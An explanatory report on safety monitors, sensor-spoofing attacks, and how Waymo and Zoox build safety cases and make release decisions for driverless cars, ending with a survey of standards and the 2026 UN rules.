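Several defences can prevent fewer crashes together than one does alone. When Chen and colleagues falsified both distance and steering, a simulated human driver prevented 69% of crashes. Adding independent emergency braking and a check that blocks extreme commands reduced this to 52%. The researchers attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver, but the command check is the more likely cause, because the driver and the check without emergency braking prevented only 38%.

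### The brakes as a target

A monitor that can stop the car also gives an attacker a way to stop it. Bloomfield and colleagues examined an experimental self-driving golf cart and concluded that false data could trigger its emergency brake in the middle of a junction. In laboratory tests, a single mistaken brake signal brought the cart to a complete halt, and it could not accelerate again until it had stopped. The researchers proposed having the cart brake only after several signals in a row.

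In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated motorway driving and inserted errors into the list of detected objects instead of attacking a sensor. A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. There were no such collisions without the errors.

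In 73% of the false braking cases, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting 0.3 seconds before braking would prevent most of these cases, but at 25 metres per second the car would travel 7.5 metres further before braking for a real obstacle. The delay would also not protect against an attacker who can sustain the illusion for longer.

False braking caused no collisions in this experiment, but it left many cars with a short gap to other traffic. When Bouferroum and colleagues added a following car to their own simulation, it ran into the back of the vehicle that had stopped for the false obstacle. An attacker controls how often such false interventions happen, so a low rate in ordinary traffic is not evidence of a low rate under attack.

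### Tests on real vehicles

In the most worrying result, presented at a security conference in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues hid an object from the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h. The attack worked in at least 96% of attempts, until the car was about 20 metres from the object. They also attacked a vehicle running widely used self-driving software. With the braking figures used in earlier examples, a car at 60 km/h needs 28 metres to stop, so if it detected the object only at 20 metres, it would hit it at about 39 km/h. A monitor that used only the same lidar could fail along with the main driving system, though one with a working radar might still brake in time.

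False obstacles can also cause braking outside the simulator. In experiments by Yahia and colleagues, a real vehicle braked for a reflection. Bouferroum and colleagues build on those experiments.

Attacks that succeed in the laboratory often fail on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods of hiding road signs from cars on four models from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The low average understates the risk to owners of an affected model, because an attacker can find out which combination works and use only that one.

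The researchers attribute much of the difference to memory. Once these cars recognise a sign, they remember it until they pass it, so an attacker has to hide the sign the whole time the car might recognise it. The same memory makes false signs more effective, because an attacker has to fool the car only once. Designers of a monitor that remembers obstacles face a similar trade-off between missing real ones and braking for false ones.

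Testing a component by itself can exaggerate the danger of an attack. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but did not change what the car did once tracking, planning and control were running. Testing this way can also miss attacks that exploit interactions between components. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced how sensor errors spread through a vehicle's software and identified 12 overlooked forms of such attacks.

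Tests of whole vehicles are still uncommon. Khan and colleagues list the lack of real-world testing among the field's main gaps, and the real-vehicle tests above provide no coverage figure for a separate monitor. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* warns that fewer collisions are not evidence of better safety, because the total doesn't show which vehicles acted on false information. For example, an attack could reduce collisions by making every car drive very slowly.

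### Analysis, repair and retesting

Safety engineers and security specialists used to work separately, although the same hazard can have an accidental or a deliberate cause. Bloomfield and colleagues adapted a standard method of hazard analysis to cover both. A team goes through each flow of data in the vehicle and asks what would happen if the data stopped, arrived late or had the wrong value. For the golf cart's camera, the team listed a hardware fault and lens tampering as causes of a missing image. Either could make the cart stop unnecessarily, and the team recommended automatic checks of the camera feed and image quality.

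They assumed an expert attacker, since anyone can buy a car and study it. Their full risk assessment has seven steps, including resolving conflicts between safety and security requirements and ranking attacks by the skill they need and the harm they could do. They also recommend that developers weigh the benefits of diverse components against the extra openings these give an attacker.

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, sets out a similar process. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage or take over, trace the possible routes of attack, rate how harmful and feasible each attack would be, and decide which risks to reduce. They then test the protections, fix the weaknesses they find and test again. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer can get a new type of vehicle approved only if it has a certified system for managing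 these risks from development until the vehicles are on the road. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering and to check whether they affect functions that the authorities have already approved.

The work by Bouferroum and colleagues illustrates one round of repair and retesting. In their simulation, the unprotected vehicle stopped for the false obstacle in every attack run. After they added a filter that removes reflected readings, the vehicle neither stopped nor crashed in any run with the original attack. On recordings from the real-vehicle experiments, the filter removed 96% of the false obstacle's readings and kept 99.99% of the 22.9 million other readings. It still deleted roughly 2,000 readings it should have kept, which could matter if many came from one pedestrian.

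The researchers define which attacks the filter covers. The false obstacle must stay in view over several scans, for example, and attacks that hide real objects are outside its scope. They also analyse an attacker who knows every setting of the filter. This is a stricter test than repeating the original attack, because a real attacker would adapt to the filter.

Retesting has to include attacks the vehicle resisted before. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise malicious network traffic, then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. An attacker who found one of these new errors could use it repeatedly, even though overall accuracy had improved.

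Passing an attack test shows that one version of the vehicle resisted the attacks the testers tried, in the conditions they used. A long run of unsuccessful attacks doesn't support a failure rate the way a run of random encounters does, because the next attacker won't choose a method at random from the testers' list. A security claim can also become false without any change to the vehicle, if somebody discovers a new attack. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically and after any update to a safety-related component or any news of a threat.

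## Developers' safety cases and release decisions

The United States has no federal performance standards for driverless vehicles, as Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* points out, so a developer largely decides for itself whether a new version of its driving software may carry passengers. Waymo and Zoox, which both equip their cars with a safety monitor, have each published an account of how they decide. Neither account gives the monitor's coverage or its rate of false interventions.

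### What companies disclose about their monitors

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its driving model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added in August 2026 that the layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer, which Waymo called AI-based, uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, as well as reasoning inspired by generative AI. Neither post explains what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

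Zoox has a collision checker that judges whether the main driving system's planned path is safe and intervenes if it isn't. In a text that the news site CleanTechnica reposted as *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, Zoox says the checker uses "its own perception and algorithms", which makes this a doer/checker design. Zoox does not specify which sensors the checker uses, so it may share sensors with the main system.

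The chipmaker NVIDIA sells driving software to carmakers. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes how the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car with driver assistance, runs an end-to-end AI driver alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", which presumably means conventionally programmed software. For driverless taxis, NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* likewise promises "independent safety checks" on its Alpamayo driving model.

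The CLA achieved the best overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle-safety assessor, tested in 2025. That score also covers how well the car protects people in a crash, so it is weak evidence about the classical stack. The outside certificates that NVIDIA lists cover its operating system, chips and development processes. They are evidence of careful engineering, but not of how many of the AI driver's mistakes the classical stack would catch.

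Waymo presents its validation layer as a reason to distrust rivals that rely on a single network from sensors to steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt would also favour Waymo, which has a head start.

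### When the monitor is a neural network too

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend safety monitors because such monitors reduce how much engineers must trust learned components. A learned monitor weakens this argument, since engineers must then trust a second network that they can't read or prove correct.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not apply when the monitor is a learned network, because the bound requires a monitor that might be perfect, and a learned one almost certainly makes some mistakes. The company must measure the monitor's coverage to show that it lowers the crash rate, and must measure it again after retraining either the monitor or the driving network.

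It is also harder to argue that the validation layer is independent of the driving model, because Waymo's model predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's path, and outputs "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, it could miss the same pedestrians that the model misses. Waymo has not disclosed how much the layer relies on them. Separate networks would help only partly if they learned from the same data, judging by the shared errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured.

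There is still a good reason to want a learned monitor. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road with clear lanes beside it. A monitor that checks only for free space would approve driving past the fire. Recognising that the car should turn around takes some understanding of what a fire is, and nobody has a short, verifiable program for that. (In Waymo's example, the understanding comes from a part of the driving model, not from the validation layer.)

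A developer could keep both advantages by running a small hand-written check alongside a learned one and letting either veto a path. Errors in the learned check could then cause false interventions, but they could never let through a path that the hand-written check had rejected. Waymo's layer may work like this, since it enforces "hard physics-based constraints". But the company describes the learned techniques as part of how the layer checks those constraints, so it is unclear whether any simple, verified rule can override them.

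### Joining the claims: Zoox's single estimate

A release rests on several conditional claims, including one about the monitor's coverage. That claim may hold only if the lidar is clean, which depends on a cleaning system, which depends on depot staff refilling a tank. Engineers link such claims so that what one guarantees satisfies the condition of the next. If no claim satisfies a condition, the developer has to keep the car out of places where the condition fails, or count the resulting crashes in the total risk.

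In its framework, published in August 2026, Zoox measures safety by the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate includes harm to anyone inside or outside the taxi. It combines risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations, including mistakes by the remote staff who send the car guidance when it requests help. Before each safety-relevant change to any of the three, Zoox updates the safety case and checks that the combined estimate still meets its targets.

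Miles per event can't simply be added, so the calculation has to go through rates. The figures in this example are invented.

| Source of risk | Miles per injury | Injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | 5 million | 0.20 |
| Vehicle faults | 20 million | 0.05 |
| Operations | 50 million | 0.02 |
| Total | 3.7 million | 0.27 |

This version would meet a target of 3 million miles per injury. An update that reduced the software's figure to 3.5 million would lower the total to 2.8 million, below the target.

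Adding the rows gives the correct total only if every harmful event appears in exactly one row, which is difficult to ensure when events have several causes. Suppose a sensor is failing, the software misjudges a cyclist because of it, and a remote worker has just approved the route. The software team may have assumed working sensors, and the hardware team may have assumed that the software would handle a failing one. Each team's figure could be correct under its own assumptions, but the total would omit the crash.

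Zoox obtains the figures in several steps, beginning with hazard analyses. Some of these trace the harm that a failed part could cause, others trace a crash back to its causes, and one looks for dangerous interactions between parts that are all working. The results determine the safety requirements and the test scenarios.

To test the driving software, engineers use a search program to find the simulated conditions in which a collision is most likely and to test variations of them. They weight the results by how often the fleet meets such conditions on real roads. They also replay recorded drives through the new software, favouring rare and dangerous moments, and stage some situations on a closed course because sensors are hard to simulate accurately. To test the vehicle, they inject faults into simulated and real hardware and check that the vehicle reaches a safe state. They also analyse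 how well the onboard monitors and backup parts cover single faults. This analysis does not cover smoke that affects several healthy sensors at once, so the tests of the driving software have to account for it.

In Zoox's last step before driverless clearance, human test drivers supervise the finished software on public roads. They use converted cars because the company's taxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Testing in a different vehicle leaves some doubt about how well the results apply to the taxi.

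The weighting is weakest for rare events. A situation that occurs once every 10 million miles has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 3 million miles of driving, roughly what Zoox's fleet has covered. Its weight would then have to come from another source or a guess. Zoox acknowledges that its main measure doesn't adequately cover rare situations, so it keeps a separate set of simulated tests. In these, the taxi must do at least as well as ordinary human drivers, however little the situations contribute to the total.

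### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) bases Waymo's safety case on the "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in industry standards, and doesn't try to calculate one total. It divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from the service around it, such as a stranger getting into the car.

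For behavioural hazards, the paper calls for developers to show that their tests cover five dimensions: how severe the harm could be, whether the car started the conflict or responded to it, which driving skill was involved, whether the system was fully working, and whether the evidence concerns single events or averages. Developers can use these dimensions to find gaps in their tests. For example, if every test of a partly failed system involved minor collisions, the developer has not yet tested severe ones in that state.

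*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. Some concern performance, such as predicted collisions per million miles compared with human drivers, compliance with traffic law and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and resolved the serious bugs. The cybersecurity criterion rates an attack mainly by how difficult it would be and how much harm it could do. The rating may also include how likely someone is to try it, if that information is available.

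The "impeded progress" criterion is especially relevant to monitors. It sets target rates for improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, with particular attention to places near fast roads, and includes an estimate of the collisions these events cause. A monitor that braked too readily should make this result worse, even if it improved the result for avoiding collisions. However, all twelve criteria apply to the vehicle as a whole, whatever its design and with or without a monitor, so none assesses the monitor by itself.

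| | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | "Significantly safer" than human drivers | No unreasonable risk |
| How the evidence comes together | One estimate of total risk, with additional tests | Judgement across twelve criteria |
| Rare, severe situations | Separate simulated test set | Separate criterion, which includes how often engineers discover new ones |
| When the company reviews the case | Before each safety-relevant change | Before safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles |
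| Numerical targets | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The companies disagree about whether total risk can be calculated. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that Zoox adds up all the risk and that she believed no one else does. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a fully quantitative total for such a complex system is "not currently achievable". Any company can add up its risk estimates, but the usefulness of the total depends on how uncertain they are. A total is useful for comparing two versions of a system if most of its parts stay the same. It is much less useful for predicting deaths, because the least certain part could be larger than all the others combined.

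Waymo's method keeps a poor result visible, whereas in a sum a good result could offset it. But the method leaves more to judgement, because failing a single criterion seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a release in the past. Waymo tries to make poor results harder to excuse by setting the targets before each evaluation. After the evaluation, the specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders. The committee drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the decision.

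The board can also approve a release with limits, such as excluding denser fog, starting with part of the fleet, capping the total mileage or allowing fewer miles in a city where the weather is less certain. If the new version might cause as many as two injuries per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of injuries to at most 0.2 while the company checks its prediction. Bishop and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for expanding in steps. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the crash data collected after release as the test of the predictions.

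### Can outsiders check the result?

Waymo and Zoox each wrote the methods by which they judge themselves. They keep their targets private, so readers can assess the reasoning but can't reproduce the release decision. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) criticizes Zoox for not defining "significantly safer" or publishing the figure its fleet currently reaches. Waymo's 2023 paper says it presents methods rather than results.

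The companies can reply that a published method gives critics something specific to challenge, and that at Waymo, people outside the testing teams write the safety case and another internal reviewer checks for bias. This separation can catch honest mistakes, but these people all work for Waymo, so it can't reassure someone who suspects that the company set its targets too low. Publishing the targets and the results would address that suspicion without revealing any software.

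The second objection is that Zoox has little driving experience. Its taxi has no controls for a test driver, so the company relied on analysis and simulation before it had many miles. Hommes said that 3 million miles now give "quite a high confidence" in the predictions. Whether that confidence is justified depends on the type of event. At the benchmark rate Waymo uses for its own cities, human drivers would have about 12 injury crashes in 3 million miles, so a fleet with only two or three on similar streets would have evidence that it does better. At the national human rate, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is about 0.03. Almost any fleet would drive that far without a death, including one several times as dangerous as human drivers. Zoox's estimate for deaths therefore still depends on the simulations and their assumptions.

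The public record doesn't resolve the question either. The Next Web reports that by March 2026, NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles that were driving themselves. The count doesn't account for severity or fault, so nobody can compare it directly with a benchmark for human drivers.

### Caution before the hazard appears

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Six days earlier, a Zoox taxi had hit the door of a parked car as the driver opened it. Both companies stressed how suddenly the danger had appeared. Waymo added that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

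Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that Waymo's comparison with a reference driver is the wrong one. The reference driver is an imaginary human who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. The comparison starts once the danger is visible, so it measures how well the car reacts, but not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down because of the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars.

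In a hypothetical case, a child steps out 12 metres ahead, and all three drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared after their reaction time.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 40 km/h | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at 21 km/h |
| Human who reacts from the same speed | 40 km/h | 1 second | Hits the child at 38 km/h |
| Human who slowed down near the school | 25 km/h | 1 second | Stops 1.6 metres short |

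The self-driving car easily beats the first human and would pass a test of its reactions. The second human reacts just as slowly as the first but doesn't hit anyone.

Koopman criticizes the type of test in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which runs new software through simulated conflicts and scores it on collisions and serious injuries. Waymo can fairly reply that this test is only one of its twelve criteria. Another of the criteria, the comparison of predicted crash rates, counts a crash no matter how late the danger appeared, so a car that habitually drove too fast past schools would do worse on it. The 2023 safety case paper also mentions limiting speed where something blocks the view.

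The reply doesn't fully answer Koopman. School drop-off makes up a tiny share of a fleet's miles, so careless driving there could go unnoticed in an excellent average. He wants companies to show that in each crash the car drove as carefully as a competent human would have. He admits he doesn't know whether either car had slowed down. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had exercised appropriate caution near the school.

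A monitor can have the same gap. If it checks each path only against visible objects, it would approve passing the SUV at 40 km/h, since nothing is in the way yet. It would need a rule for what might be hidden, like the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that assumes a top speed for a pedestrian who might be behind a parked car.

### Certificates whose conditions the machine checks

Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates for conditions that change during a trip, such as the need to slow down near a school. Experts check the safety argument beforehand, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The machine then checks the conditions while it operates to determine which safety guarantee currently applies.

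In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with a tractor and a baler that controls the tractor's speed and steering. The machines may come from different manufacturers, and there are too many combinations to analyse each in advance. Each machine's certificate lists what the machine guarantees, what it requires of other machines, and the facts it must establish during operation ("runtime evidence"). AND and OR gates connect each guarantee to its conditions.

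One hazard is that a stationary tractor starts moving by itself. Near houses, where bystanders are common, the tractor's controls must meet a stricter safety level than in a remote field. The baler's certificate therefore has three levels. If the tractor guarantees the stricter safety level, full automation is available. If it guarantees only the lower one, full automation is limited to certain areas, which the machines could identify from GPS and a map. Otherwise the baler can't steer the tractor or start it from standstill.

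A driverless car could use a similar certificate. This one is invented and uses the earlier braking figures.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Stops for a stationary obstacle at up to 50 km/h | Lidar working AND brakes working AND clear view of at least 25 metres |
| Stops for a stationary obstacle at up to 25 km/h | Lidar working AND brakes working AND clear view of at least 10 metres |
| No guarantee while moving, so the car must stop | None |

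If smoke cuts the view to 15 metres, the first guarantee no longer applies and the car has to slow to 25 km/h. It travels about 17 metres while slowing, and neither of the first two guarantees covers it over that distance. Engineers would have to require a view longer than the stopping distance, or make the car slow down as soon as the view starts to shrink.

*Overture*, a guide from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Schneider works, describes software that turns a certificate into a small monitoring program. The program has about 150 lines of fixed code and about ten more for each element of the certificate, so people can review all of it. It takes a majority vote over recent readings, which stops one bad reading from cancelling a guarantee but delays the response to a real change.

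A monitor with short, readable logic restores some of the simplicity that a learned monitor lacks. Its inputs may still come from a neural network, and if they are wrong, the guarantee will be wrong too. A machine can only partly observe some conditions, which Schneider and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. For a car, one such condition is the grip of the road ahead.

### When the road breaks an assumption

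A certificate can respond only to conditions that somebody wrote down. Developers also learn from fleet data that the safety argument itself was wrong, sometimes without a crash. Suppose engineers set a car's minimum following distance by assuming that no vehicle ahead would brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, and the fleet's logs then show a van braking at 10. The assumption is false even if the car stopped in time because the gap was larger than the minimum.

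A sound process would treat this as a reason to reopen the safety case:

1. Limit the risk immediately, for example by increasing the following distance or suspending service on fast roads.
2. Find every claim that uses the assumption. The monitor's braking threshold, the simulated traffic and the estimated crash rate may all depend on the same figure.
3. Search old logs for other violations to estimate how often they happen.
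4. Recalculate the risk, change the software or the conditions of use, and repeat the release decision.

The second step is easy to neglect. If engineers corrected the main driving system but left the old limit in the simulator, the new version would pass tests in which no van brakes harder than that limit. Schneider and colleagues want safety cases in a form that software can analyse, partly so it can help trace which claims a change affects.

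Companies already have parts of this process. Waymo's twelfth criterion requires continuous monitoring for new risks, with power to suspend all or part of the service. Zoox may restrict, pause or ground its fleet after an unexpected event, and it uses what it learns to update the safety case. The smoke recall, three weeks before Zoox published its framework, is the sort of event that should lead to such a review. An update that improves smoke detection would fix the software, but the safety case would also need a new estimate of how often taxis encounter smoke and evidence of whether the collision checker can detect objects through it.

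A formal check before each software, hardware or operational change would not catch every broken assumption, because assumptions can also break when conditions outside the company change. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want a safety case to show why the system will stay trustworthy as its environment and the threats to it change and as it develops faults.

### What standards and regulators require

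UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, treats the safety case as the central document. Its definition of a safety case, which Favarò and colleagues quote in their 2023 paper, ties the argument to a particular use in a particular environment, so a developer can't apply a safety case for quiet suburbs unchanged to a city centre. The definition doesn't mention a separate monitor.

ISO/TS 5083 deals specifically with the safety of automated driving systems. It was still a draft when Waymo wrote its 2023 paper, and the International Organization for Standardization published it in 2025. The draft called for explicit criteria for accepting the risk from each known source of harm, within the intended use and operational design domain (ODD). A monitor's false interventions are a known source of harm, so a developer following the draft would need a criterion for them as well as for missed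 hazards.

The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 have more legal force. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that there are two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale. It is binding there, and participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. It has no legal effect in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

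News reports gave different dates for the rules to take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected date about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may differ because there are two texts under separate agreements.

The rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than one based on the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired, and regulators can cite the word "careful" when asking Koopman's question about caution near a school. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must provide a safety case, tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and reports on the vehicles after release. An auditor must also examine the company's system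 for managing safety. Simulators and other test tools must meet their own credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

The rules set no single pass mark. Sidley describes the safety case as an alternative to one fixed performance measure, and a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs likewise puts more weight on safety management, the safety case and data from vehicles in service. The published summaries list no requirement for a separate safety monitor. According to the summaries, the car must avoid collisions and carry out a safe fallback manoeuvre when necessary, and a manufacturer may use a monitor to show that the car can do both. In the rules, "monitoring" refers to the manufacturer tracking its fleet, not to a device in the car.

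According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a vehicle can't rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. A neural network can still serve as a monitor that checks paths if the manufacturer trains it beforehand and keeps it fixed between releases. That at least ensures that a coverage figure refers to a definite version of the monitor, since a network that kept learning on the road could change before anyone finished measuring it.

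Approval under these rules will mean that an authority has examined the company's argument and found it adequate. The public will see a coverage figure only if the authority or the company publishes one. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.
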